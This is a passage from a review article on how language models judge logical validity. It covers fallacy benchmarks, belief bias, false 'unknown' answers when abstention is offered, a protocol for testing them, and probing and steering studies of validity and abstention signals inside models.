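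This is a good reason not to call the base models' completions fallacies. The prompts didn't ask whether anything followed, and "Therefore," invites a conclusion. But the experiment measured only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show that they used those two habits. The experiment also casts doubt on the models' successes, because a base model that completes modus ponens correctly may not be reasoning logically, and only the matched invalid prompt reveals this. The near-zero scores on "nothing follows" for PaLM 2 and the base versions of Llama 3 also came from base models, so they are weak evidence about the instruction-tuned models that most people use.

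### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

By the end of 2025, several models could judge syllogisms almost perfectly. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 76 valid and 84 invalid syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion followed. They wrote 40 of these by hand and made the rest by substituting nonsense words, reversing the order of the premises, or doing both. Six models averaged above 95% across four kinds of prompt and three randomness settings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Five models scored below 70%.

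Two of the weaker models had similar accuracy but made opposite errors. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking accepted only 42.8% of the valid syllogisms, but 99.2% of those it accepted were valid. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93.1% of the valid ones, but only 61.0% of those it accepted were valid. From these figures and the numbers of items, one can calculate how often each model accepted an invalid syllogism, and from that its sensitivity.

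| | Accepts valid | Accepts invalid | Accuracy | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 43% | 0.3% | 72.7% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | 68.4% | 1.4 |

Qwen and Gemma differ by only four points in accuracy, but Gemma has much lower sensitivity, meaning it was much worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Qwen could tell them apart fairly well but accepted too few of the valid ones. Its sensitivity is about the same as model D's, and with no response bias it would have scored around 90%. The sensitivity estimate for Qwen is rough because it depends on a very small share of accepted invalid items and pools 12 combinations of prompt and setting.

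Someone who relied on Qwen to check arguments would have seen it reject more than half of the sound ones, but a test made only of invalid syllogisms would have ranked it among the best models.

### Believable conclusions

People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, whatever its logic. Psychologists call this belief bias or a content effect. Two examples in Poddar and colleagues' paper show how to test for it. In the first, all things with an engine need oil and cars need oil, so cars have engines. In the second, all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. Both arguments are invalid because they affirm the consequent, with "all" in place of "if". A reasoner who rejects only the second has probably used knowledge about mice rather than logic.

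Believability also affects performance on valid arguments. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, the smaller Llama 3 base model drew a correct conclusion from 70.7% of valid premise pairs when the conclusion was true in the real world, and from 52.6% when it was false.

Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias as a model's accuracy on items where logic and belief agree minus its accuracy on items where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models did better on the first group, and the average difference was 10.8 points. However, this measure mixes belief bias with response bias. The researchers labelled nonsense conclusions "unbelievable", which gave the two groups very different shares of invalid arguments. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 items where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A program that rejected every argument would therefore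 score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which the measure would count as a belief bias of 52 points.

This accounts for some of the largest reported effects. Qwen3-Next Thinking had a reported belief bias of 28 points. If it had ignored believability and rejected arguments at its usual rates, the difference would have been about 30 points. Believable conclusions probably swayed Gemma 3 27B by around 11 points. Its reported bias was −13.7 points, which would suggest a preference for unbelievable conclusions, but its tendency to accept arguments would by itself have produced about −25.

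The same labels also undermine the study's claim that the best models struggle to judge plausibility. The models were doing what the prompts asked, which was only to judge whether a conclusion followed. The best models agreed with the believability labels on about 52% of the 160 items, and a perfect logician would agree with them on 82 items, or 51%.

The evidence that belief bias shrinks in better models is stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 99.2% of the items where logic and belief conflict, so any effect of either kind must be very small.

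Nonsense words such as "blargs" keep prior beliefs out of a test item, but they can make it harder in other ways. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested the four conditional forms with rules about what people must do. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 83.1% of items that fitted common sense, 78.8% of items that contradicted it and 73.1% of nonsense items. If belief were the only influence, accuracy on the nonsense items should have fallen between the other two. Comparing only the nonsense items with those that fitted common sense would therefore have overestimated the effect of belief.

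### Human-like fallacies in harder problems

Some invalid arguments are tempting even when their content is neutral. For example: "Ann is quiet and clever, or Ann is tall and athletic. Ann is quiet. So Ann is clever." The conclusion doesn't follow, because Ann may be tall, athletic and quiet without being clever. The argument is invalid even if "or" means "exactly one of the two", since only the second half of the first premise is true in that case.

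The erotetic theory of reasoning, a psychological theory, holds that the invalid conclusion is tempting because people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers and the second as a clue. "Quiet" matches the first answer, so they drop the other too early. In an experiment with a similar problem about playing cards, 60% of people accepted the invalid conclusion.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) turned this theory into a test. A program generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy and set them in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory. The researchers asked 38 models what followed from the premises and told them that the answer could be nothing. Another model translated each reply into logical notation, and a solver checked whether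 the reply followed from the premises.

When models that users rated more highly made errors, a larger share of those errors were the fallacies that the theory predicts for people. This share had a correlation of 0.36 with user rating (p = 0.027) and of 0.49 with training compute among the 19 models with compute estimates. Overall accuracy didn't rise with rating, so the larger share suggests that higher-rated models committed more of these fallacies and didn't just make fewer errors of other kinds.

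Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced fallacies in many models, as it does in people. The order of the premises doesn't affect which conclusions follow from them, so this is good evidence that the errors come from how models process the problem rather than from an unusual but consistent reading of it.

The study is a limited test of discrimination. All its test problems came from a search for fallacies, with no matched set of valid arguments, so no one can calculate d′ from them. Any statement that followed from the premises counted as correct, so a model could succeed by repeating a premise. The correlations are modest, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

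Models also make errors with probability words. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy was 44.7% on the invalid step from "might" to "probably" and 68.3% on the step from "probably" to "certain". Accuracy was also low, at 54.7%, on a valid version of modus tollens with "probably". These models therefore had a general difficulty with probability words, not just a tendency to accept invalid arguments. Some of them were very small, so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

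A model that can recognise a fallacy may still be persuaded by one during an argument. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose factual questions that a model had answered correctly and then argued for a wrong answer. After three arguments that relied on the double meaning of a word, Llama 3.1 405B had avoided switching to the wrong answer in only 29.4% of cases. That figure includes replies that expressed uncertainty, so "I don't know" would have counted as resisting the argument.

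### The simple forms in 2026

Models now rarely make the basic error when the wording is plain. As recently as 2025, whether they made it depended on the argument's form. In Ozeki and colleagues' study of rules with "must", GPT-4o did well on modus ponens and affirming the consequent, but worse on modus tollens and worst on denying the antecedent. In that last form, it might conclude that Mia needn't submit assignments because the rule covers first-year students and she isn't one. GPT-4o probably wasn't reading the rules as "if and only if", since it mostly didn't affirm the consequent. Negation is a likelier cause, because both forms that gave it trouble contain one. Worked examples raised its accuracy across all the forms from 78% to 92%.

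By September 2026, two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, were close to perfect on Kean and Boix-Adsera's matched items. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The items included made-up words and phrasings of the rule such as "all trains are clean", so familiar content can't explain the result. A habit of answering "invalid" can't explain it either, because half of the items were valid.

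In October 2026, Ozeki and colleagues published a comparison of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and models that don't do this by default. All four reasoning models accepted every modus ponens and modus tollens and rejected every plainly invalid control, such as "It must be raining or snowing, therefore it must be raining". The three non-reasoning models also accepted all the valid items. On the two kinds of invalid control, they averaged 57% and 63% correct when they answered directly, and 88% and 90% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the answers marked wrong came from the model that often answered "undetermined", which the answer key counts as an error.

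The controls didn't include affirming the consequent, but other items, on which formal logic and everyday judgment disagree, help explain why models accept invalid arguments. For example, most people infer from "You may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake, although standard formal systems don't license that inference. Olmo 3.1, an open model, has a reasoning and a non-reasoning version built on the same base model. When the prompt didn't say which standard to use, the reasoning version followed formal logic on 66.7% of these items, and the non-reasoning version, working step by step, did so on 33.9%. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, the figures were 92.5% and 91.9%. The two versions therefore differed mainly in the standard they applied by default and hardly at all in their ability to apply formal logic. A tester who hadn't specified the standard would have mistaken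 this for a difference in logical skill.

None of these studies tested the frontier models of late 2026 on the simple conditional forms. But since much smaller models are already close to perfect on them, a frontier model is unlikely to affirm the consequent in a short, plainly worded item. The remaining errors occur in harder or disguised items, with nested alternatives, probability words or a persuasive speaker. Anyone testing for the fallacy today should therefore embed it in such items and pair each one with a valid version that differs in as few words as possible.

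## Testing whether offering "unknown" produces the answer

A model that answers "unknown" to an item affirming the consequent is marked correct, even if it chose "unknown" only because the option was offered. A tester can check for this by using items whose correct answer is "true" or "false" and comparing the model's answers with and without the "unknown" option. Any "unknown" on these items is a false abstention. If the model answers correctly when offered only "true" and "false" but switches to "unknown" when that is added, the extra option may have produced the answer.

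Ling and colleagues first posted a study using this comparison in July 2025 and have since revised it to include 2026 models. They call the effect Abstention Inflation and attribute it to a trained default. They think models learn to imitate the form of abstention rather than express uncertainty.

### Adding the option

The main experiments used three small commercial models and 1,000 items, 500 from FLD and 500 from FOLIO. The correct answer was "true" for half of each set and "false" for the other half. The baseline prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by "true" or "false". The second prompt added a third answer, "unknown" for FLD and "uncertain" for FOLIO.

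| Model | Dataset | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with it | Answered "unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

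On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points, from about 79% to 59%, and the models answered "unknown" on 34.5% of items. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on more FLD items than it had answered correctly before.

The researchers also added "unknown" as a fifth option to 2,000 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and reasoning about short passages. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and the models chose "unknown" about 2% of the time. The ease of the questions doesn't fully explain this low rate, because GPT-5.4-nano got just 50.6% of the passage questions right but answered "unknown" on only 5.6% of them. A model that chose "unknown" whenever it was unsure would have done so far more often.

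A more likely explanation is that "unknown" means something different in the two formats. A question with four listed answers implies that one of them is right, so a model can pick the best. When the question is whether a hypothesis follows from some facts, "the facts don't settle it" is an ordinary answer, and only the logic prompts mentioned that possibility. But *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that explicit abstention options consistently increased abstention on multiple-choice medical questions too.

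Models can also underuse an option to abstain. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from ten-option mathematics questions and told models to abstain if none of the remaining options was valid. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong answer on 13.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly on every run, and on 21.7% when the instructions didn't warn that all the options might be invalid. So the same model abstains too much in one format and too little in another, which a general tendency to answer "unknown" can't explain.

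### Changing the format and the word

Several surface features mattered little. When Ling and colleagues relabelled the three answers A, B and C, the share of "unknown" answers changed by at most 6.3 points for any model and dataset, and by 1.7 points on average. Moving "unknown" to first or second place in the list changed it by at most 4.1 points. Replacing "unknown" with synonyms such as "indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no significant difference.

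The researchers then replaced "unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "unknown", with the rate changing by 2.5 points on average and 6.2 at most. "Triangular" made up more than 30% of answers on FLD and 14% to 21% on FOLIO. One model's explanation included the phrase "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

The researchers conclude from this that the extra option triggers the answer, whatever its label. But they changed only the label, and the instruction still asked whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined" (for FOLIO, "true, false, or uncertain"). A person given that instruction and the answers "True", "False" and "Triangular" would also work out that "Triangular" stands for "undetermined", so the experiment shows that models can infer what an odd label means. To show that models are drawn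 to any third option, the researchers would also have had to remove "undetermined" from the instruction. The multiple-choice results suggest that an extra option is not enough by itself.

How often models answer "unknown" may depend more on the prompt's instructions than on whether that option is offered. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on questions about social groups, with and without an "unknown" option. When the prompt included both that option and a warning about bias, models often chose "unknown" even though the text gave the answer.

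### Removing the option

In the most informative part of the study, each model had to choose "true" or "false" on the items it had answered "unknown". Random guessing would be right about half the time, but the three models were right on 66.1% of these items.

That figure is easy to misread as meaning that the models knew two-thirds of the answers. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and flips a coin on the rest. Its accuracy is then

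a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

With a = 0.661, k is about 0.32. Out of 100 abstentions, the models would be able to answer 32 without guessing and would guess on the other 68, getting 34 of those right by luck. About a third of the abstentions could therefore be on items that the models were able to answer without guessing. Since the models abstained on 34.5% of the items, this is about 11% of all items.

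Accuracy after removal varied widely across the models and datasets, from 52.5% to 83.4%, which gives a known share between 5% and 67%. GPT-5.4-nano on FLD had the lowest accuracy. Its forced answers were no better than chance, and it produced about a third of all the abstentions in the study.

Ling and colleagues call the 32% a strict lower bound, but the true share could be smaller. After the model's first attempt, they sent a follow-up message in which they removed the "unknown" option, urged the model to pay more attention, and added, "This can be reasoned out based on objective factors." Some of the correct answers may have come from proofs the model found only on its second attempt.

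The mix of true and false items could also have raised the score. Chance is 50% only if either the items the model abstained on or its guesses are evenly split between true and false. If two-thirds of those items were false, a model that always guessed "false" would score about 67%. The researchers don't report accuracy separately for true and false items.

The baseline answers, given before any of this encouragement, suggest a lower figure. The models lost 19.8 points of accuracy by abstaining on 34.5% of items, so about 57 of every 100 abstentions replaced a correct answer, assuming that gains and losses on the other items cancelled out. The formula then gives a known share of about 15%. The researchers' regression implies a similar share. Across the logic tests, accuracy fell 5.6 points for each 10-point rise in "unknown" answers. The fall would be 5 points if every abstention replaced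 a coin flip and 10 if every abstention replaced an answer certain to be correct.

The formula can also predict a model's accuracy with the "unknown" option from its accuracy without it. If a model answered "unknown" whenever it would otherwise have guessed, its new accuracy would equal its known share, 2a − 1. GPT-5.4-nano scored 61.9% on FLD without the option, so its predicted accuracy with the option is 23.8%, and it scored 23.2%. The prediction is within four points of the result in all six rows of the table.

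The 19.8-point drop is about what one would see if the models had simply stopped guessing, so it doesn't by itself show that offering "unknown" kept them from giving answers they knew. The match may be partly luck, because the models still got about 6% of items wrong when they could have abstained, which suggests that some of their baseline errors were probably confident mistakes rather than unlucky guesses.

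People who answer "don't know" may know even less about the answer than models that answer "unknown". *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007) asked respondents who had chosen "don't know" to give their best guess, and they did no better than chance. The models did better than chance, so they had at least partial knowledge of some questions they had answered with "unknown".

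### Asking for reasons and reading the reasoning

When the models abstained, they almost always chose the explanation that the item gave too little information to determine an answer. Ling and colleagues regard this as a failure of self-knowledge, because the models could answer many of these items when forced to.

However, the models may have been accurately reporting a mistaken conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof and decides that none exists has reached a wrong conclusion rather than abstained out of uncertainty. This is the same mistake as treating a theorem prover's timeout as evidence that a conclusion doesn't follow. Such a model might be quite confident in its "unknown" answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its answer indicates whether the answer is right but not whether the question was answerable.

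If the written reasoning reached "true" or "false" and the model then answered "unknown", something must have overridden the conclusion. The researchers used a separate classifier to judge whether the reasoning supported the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. Across all the logic items, the classifier failed to find the correct label in 34.4% of the baseline reasoning and in 37.0% of the reasoning written with "unknown" available. Accuracy fell by far more than this 2.6-point difference, so the researchers infer that offering "unknown" usually left the reasoning intact and that a late step replaced its conclusion.

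The evidence for this is weak on the items that matter most, those where a model had answered "unknown". The classifier read the correct label in 40.6% of these cases and the opposite label in 37.4%. When it read either label, it was correct 52% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the trace results can't establish the claim on their own.

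The two worked examples also fit a different explanation. In the first, from FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano had to judge whether Jack is "a thing and an iPhone". The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is either a human or a phone. In FOLIO, "either ... or" means exactly one, so Jack is not a phone, and the hypothesis is false. The model wrote that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone, gave the example of a human Jack who wasn't one, and answered "uncertain".

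The researchers count this reasoning as reaching "false" because it showed that the hypothesis didn't follow. But a hypothesis that doesn't follow may still be true. The model never ruled out that Jack was both a human and an iPhone, so its answer matched its reasoning. The researchers checked 300 of the classifier's classifications by hand. If they used the same standard throughout, they will have overestimated how often the reasoning contained the right answer.

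In the second example, from FLD, a chain of five facts proves that "Kendra is presidential". Without the "unknown" option, the model wrote out the whole chain. With the option, it stopped when it needed a statement that the facts didn't give directly, although it could have derived that statement from other facts. The option seems to have made the model stop searching early. Nothing in its reasoning suggests that it found the answer and then discarded it.

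### Looking inside the model and comparing training stages

The researchers also used a "logit lens" on Olmo 3 7B, an open model, to look for evidence of a late override. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and turns the output of the last one into probabilities for the next word. A logit lens applies this final step to the output of earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would predict if processing stopped there.

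The researchers compared the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. For each, they measured how much adding "unknown" to the prompt raised the odds of that word relative to the two other answers. The rise came mainly in the last eight of the 33 layers. At the final layer, the odds increased by a factor of roughly 120,000 in the instruction-tuned version, 220 in the base model, and 2 in the reinforcement-learning version.

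The size of these factors depends on the baseline prompt, which asked for exactly one of two words, neither of them "unknown". Any model that follows instructions well will give a forbidden word almost no probability, and a much higher probability once the prompt permits it. The instruction-tuned version should show the largest rise for that reason alone. The researchers also didn't measure whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer. They inferred that the layers did from the rerun and from the absence of an earlier rise in "unknown".

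Comparing finished answers gives better evidence about training. Ling and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In the two smallest models, instruction tuning increased both accuracy and false abstentions. On FLD, false abstentions rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, instruction tuning still improved accuracy, but abstention barely differed between the two versions.

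The rates converged as size increased because the instruction-tuned models answered "unknown" less often and the base models answered it more often. Instruction tuning can't be the only source of the habit if larger base models also develop it. The models also differed in more than training, since the base models received the prompt as plain text and the tuned ones received it in a chat format. Instruction tuning is a likely cause in small models, but the results don't show which of its training examples are responsible.

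### A bias rather than a blind habit

The "unknown" answers in this study reflected both the items' logic and the models' uncertainty, so they weren't a trained default in the strict sense. The models answered "unknown" on 85.1% of open items and 34.5% of determinate items, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4. If they had answered "unknown" out of habit, regardless of the item, d′ would be zero.

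The models also abstained on the items that they were more likely to get wrong. When they could answer "unknown" but chose "true" or "false", they were right about 91% of the time, compared with 79% at baseline. If they had chosen "unknown" at random, accuracy on the remaining items would have stayed at 79%. Abstention rose with the number of proof steps (a correlation of 0.32), as expected if the models were failing to find longer proofs.

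Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though, because the rate of false abstention could exceed 20% on problems with only one to three steps. Randomness doesn't explain the abstentions either. When the researchers reran the abstained items three times, the models answered "unknown" all three times on 66.1% of them, compared with the 8.2% expected if they had abstained at random at their usual rates. Raising the randomness setting to its maximum added at most 7.4 points. But a model that fails to find a particular proof will probably fail again, so the repeated abstentions aren't evidence against difficulty as a cause.

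The results are best described as a response bias toward "unknown" (c of about −0.3). The models can partly tell determinate items from open ones, but it takes too little uncertainty for them to answer "unknown". The prompt and the models' training probably both affect this threshold.

It is less certain how far this applies to stronger models. All three commercial models were small versions run on a partner company's own hardware. The researchers say this made the models perform very differently from the public versions.

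Some larger models show the same bias, at least when they can't write out their reasoning. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 204 FOLIO items, written as logical formulas, to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked for only the answer. The prompt told the models to use "unknown" only if the premises left both sides possible. GPT-5.2 used it on 41.5% of the determinate items and 88.4% of the open ones, for a sensitivity of about 1.4. Claude used it on 72.6% and 81.2%, for a sensitivity of only 0.3, so "unknown" was close to a true default for Claude in this setting. The experiment had no version without the "unknown" option, so it can't show how many of the determinate items marked "unknown" the models would otherwise have answered correctly.

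Written reasoning seems to reduce the bias without removing it. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on computer-generated arguments with the answers "true", "false" and "uncertain". "Uncertain" was correct for 34.9% of the items, but GPT-4o-mini gave that answer 67.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5, a reasoning model from April 2026, gave it 43.0% of the time. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 11.2% of the items. It answered "uncertain" 8.1 points too often, so at least seven in ten of its errors were false abstentions. It made these errors even though the "uncertain" items are easy to spot, because the statement to be judged appears in the text only if the answer is "true" or "false". A rule that used this and one other surface cue scored 79.6% without any reasoning.

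### A protocol for testing a model

A reader can run a better-controlled version of the experiment with a few hundred items.

1. Collect items whose correct answers are "true", "false" and "unknown", in equal numbers, and record how many steps each proof needs. Use the same subjects and sentence patterns in all three groups.

2. Put each determinate item to the model in separate conversations, once with the answers "true" and "false" and once with "unknown" added. Ask for written reasoning both times. Put the open items to it with all three answers.

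3. Repeat the three-answer version with "Triangular" in place of "unknown", and remove every mention of undetermined or uncertain answers from the instructions. If the model still often chooses "Triangular", a third option is enough to attract it. If it doesn't, the wording that permits an undetermined answer is the more likely cause.

4. In two further conversations per item, ask "Do the statements guarantee that this is true?" and "Do the statements guarantee that this is false?", with "yes" and "no" as the answers. Yes and no means "true", no and yes means "false", and two noes mean "unknown". Huang and colleagues used such questions as one stage of a procedure for correcting false abstentions. Unlike a forced choice between "true" and "false", the pair has a correct answer for every item and doesn't reveal that a proof exists. Guessing gets both questions right only a quarter of the time.

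5. Calculate how often the model answers "unknown" on open and on determinate items, and from these its sensitivity and response bias. Don't judge a prompt by the fall in false abstentions alone. The procedure that Huang and colleagues tested reduced Claude's from 72.6% to 53.3%, but its correct "unknown" answers also fell, from 81.2% to 69.6%.

6. Take the determinate items on which the model answered "unknown", and find its accuracy on them in the two-answer version, separately for true and false items. Average the two percentages and apply 2a − 1. For example, if the model gets 24 of 40 true items and 48 of 60 false items right, the percentages are 60% and 80%, the average is 70%, and the known share is about 40%. Averaging in this way keeps a habit of guessing "false" from passing as knowledge.

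7. Compare the known share for short and long proofs. A high share on short proofs suggests that the option is suppressing answers that the model could have given. If the share is near zero and abstention rises with proof length, the model is probably failing to find the proofs. In that case, give it more room to reason and see whether its false abstentions decrease.

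## Examining what the model represents before it answers

A model that accepts an invalid argument may have failed to detect that the conclusion doesn't follow, or it may have detected this and accepted the argument anyway. Both failures produce the same answer, but the first calls for better reasoning and the second for a better link between the reasoning and the reply. To tell them apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes the text.

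### Reading a signal and removing it

In Qwen3-8B, each layer represents each word or piece of a word as 4,096 numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and compares the sum with a threshold. To build a probe for validity, a researcher runs the model on arguments labelled valid or invalid, finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and tests the probe on new arguments. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about validity, though a probe can also do well by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers give words random labels and test whether a probe can learn those too.

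Information that a probe can read may not affect the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that it may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later steps. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found an example in models that count objects in images. Probes could read the count from the final layer's activations for the objects, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. Changing the objects' activations in the middle layers did affect it, although probes could recover little about the count there.

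A researcher has to intervene on a model's activations to find out whether the model uses some information. Ablation removes part of the activations and lets the rest of the model run. Patching replaces that part with activations from another input, and steering adds to it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ablation to examine a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations into small features and removed three sets of equal size. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

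### A small subspace for validity

Kean and Boix-Adsera used probes and ablation on the matched items that Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B had judged almost perfectly. Probes detected validity with near-perfect accuracy by layer 21 of 36 in Qwen and layer 24 of 48 in Gemma. They also detected which half of the conditional the second premise concerned, and whether it affirmed or denied that half. Those two facts together determine validity, but no weighted sum of them can separate the valid forms from the invalid ones. The probes' success in detecting validity therefore suggests that the models had already combined the two facts.

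The researchers then searched each layer for the smallest set of directions in the activations that would preserve the model's answers when they replaced everything else with an average value. Two directions were enough in layer 22 of Qwen, and one was enough in layer 21 of Gemma. With only these directions kept, the two models' accuracy averaged 96–99% on new content, new phrasings and made-up words. When the researchers removed only these directions, accuracy fell from 97–99% to about 50%, which is chance.

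Removing the subspace had little effect on factual knowledge, memory for words, arithmetic or the prediction of ordinary text. The exception was a deduction task with invented categories, where both interventions reduced performance. Some of the task's false statements reverse an "all" premise, which is the same fallacy as affirming the consequent, so an overlap is unsurprising.

The models had to answer "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, so the subspace might have represented the choice of digit rather than validity. It did in the last layer tested in Qwen, where removing it ruined the model's answers to knowledge questions with the options 1 and 2 but not to the same questions with the options A and B. In the middle layers, removing the subspace left the answers to both versions intact, so the choice of digit can't explain the main result.

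This is good causal evidence that both models compute something close to validity and base their answers on it. It is weaker evidence about "unknown" answers, which weren't an option. Every invalid item affirmed the consequent or denied the antecedent, so the premises always left its conclusion undetermined. The subspace could therefore represent either "this doesn't follow" or "the premises leave this open". Adding invalid arguments whose premises refute the conclusion would distinguish these possibilities. The models also made too few errors for the study to show whether the signal is present when a model accepts a fallacy.

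### When content distorts the signal

When a believable conclusion misleads a model, the model's internal signal of validity may itself be wrong. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B rejected 98.0% of invalid syllogisms with false conclusions but only 67.5% of those with true ones.

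The researchers calculated a direction for validity by subtracting the average activations for arguments that a model judged invalid from the average for those it judged valid. They found a direction for truth in the same way, from a task in which the model judged single statements true or false. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models. The similarity between the validity direction and the directions for two unrelated judgments was between −0.17 and 0.13. Steering along the truth direction changed the models' verdicts on validity, and steering along the validity direction changed their verdicts on truth.

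If validity and truth share a direction, a model that accepts a believable fallacy may lack a clear signal that the inference is invalid, rather than ignoring one. However, steering worked only in late layers, and the researchers built the directions from the models' own verdicts rather than the correct answers. The overlap may partly reflect a shared "yes" answer, just as representations in Qwen's last layer reflected the choice of digit. The overlap also doesn't fully explain the errors, because step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effect of believability but left the two directions about as similar as before.

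### Impossible questions that models answer anyway

*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, published in August 2026, examined questions that break a formal rule, such as asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models often answer such questions anyway, giving 0 for this one. The researchers paired impossible maths and coding questions with similar answerable ones and gave them to 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

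A single direction in the models' activations, measured before they had written anything, separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.939. AUC is the probability that a random impossible question scores higher than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result is correlational. It also held in six base models, with an average AUC of about 0.98, so instruction tuning isn't the source of the signal.

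The researchers compared this direction with the one for safety refusal, which they found by contrasting 50 harmful requests with 50 harmless ones. The average cosine similarity was only 0.087, and it was already low in the base models. They conclude that the models represent the impossibility internally, but that this signal doesn't reach the mechanism that triggers refusal. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is therefore unlikely to also teach it to reject impossible questions. But the low similarity doesn't explain why a model answers them, because pointing out that an expression is undefined is different from refusing to help. The models almost never used the language of refusal for these questions.

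The researchers used steering to test whether the impossibility direction causally affects models' replies. They added it to answerable questions to see whether models would start to treat them as invalid, and subtracted it from impossible questions that models had recognised as invalid to see whether the models would then answer. The table shows the percentage of replies that changed, minus the percentage that changed with a random direction.

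| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | +33 | +38 | +35 | +44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | weak | +48 | +35 | +40 |
| Qwen3-14B | weak | weak | +37 | +52 |
| Qwen3-8B | weak | +42 | +22 | +24 |

In most of the weak cases, strong steering made the model's text degenerate before it changed many replies.

The signal can therefore influence the reply, but it may have been too weak in the cases where the models failed. The researchers also calculated a direction separating the impossible questions that models recognised as invalid from those they answered. Its average similarity to the impossibility direction was 0.40. The positive value means that the impossibility signal was weaker, on average, for the questions the models answered. This suggests that the models partly failed to recognise that these questions were impossible,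 and also failed to act on what they did recognise.

The results were much weaker for questions about passages that don't contain the answer, which are closer to affirming the consequent. Adding the impossibility direction changed replies only 4 to 24 points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting the impossibility direction gave no usable result, because each model had recognised at most four of these questions as unanswerable.

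### A circuit for committing or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, September 2026). They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions: open questions with no known answer, questions about passages, and questions that require several documents, one of which was missing. None of the questions were logic problems.

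The margin for each question is the score of the most likely first word of an answer minus the score of the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.811, but it was still positive for between 11% (Qwen3.5 9B) and 41% (Gemma 3 4B) of unanswerable questions.

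The researchers then attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between words, and to the blocks in each layer that process each word's information. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates open in one run and closed in another. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure make up the circuit, typically about 5% of the model. The parts they call commitment-promoting were concentrated in earlier layers than the parts they call abstention-promoting. In their account, the model builds up a tendency to answer, and the later signal to abstain is often too weak to reverse it.

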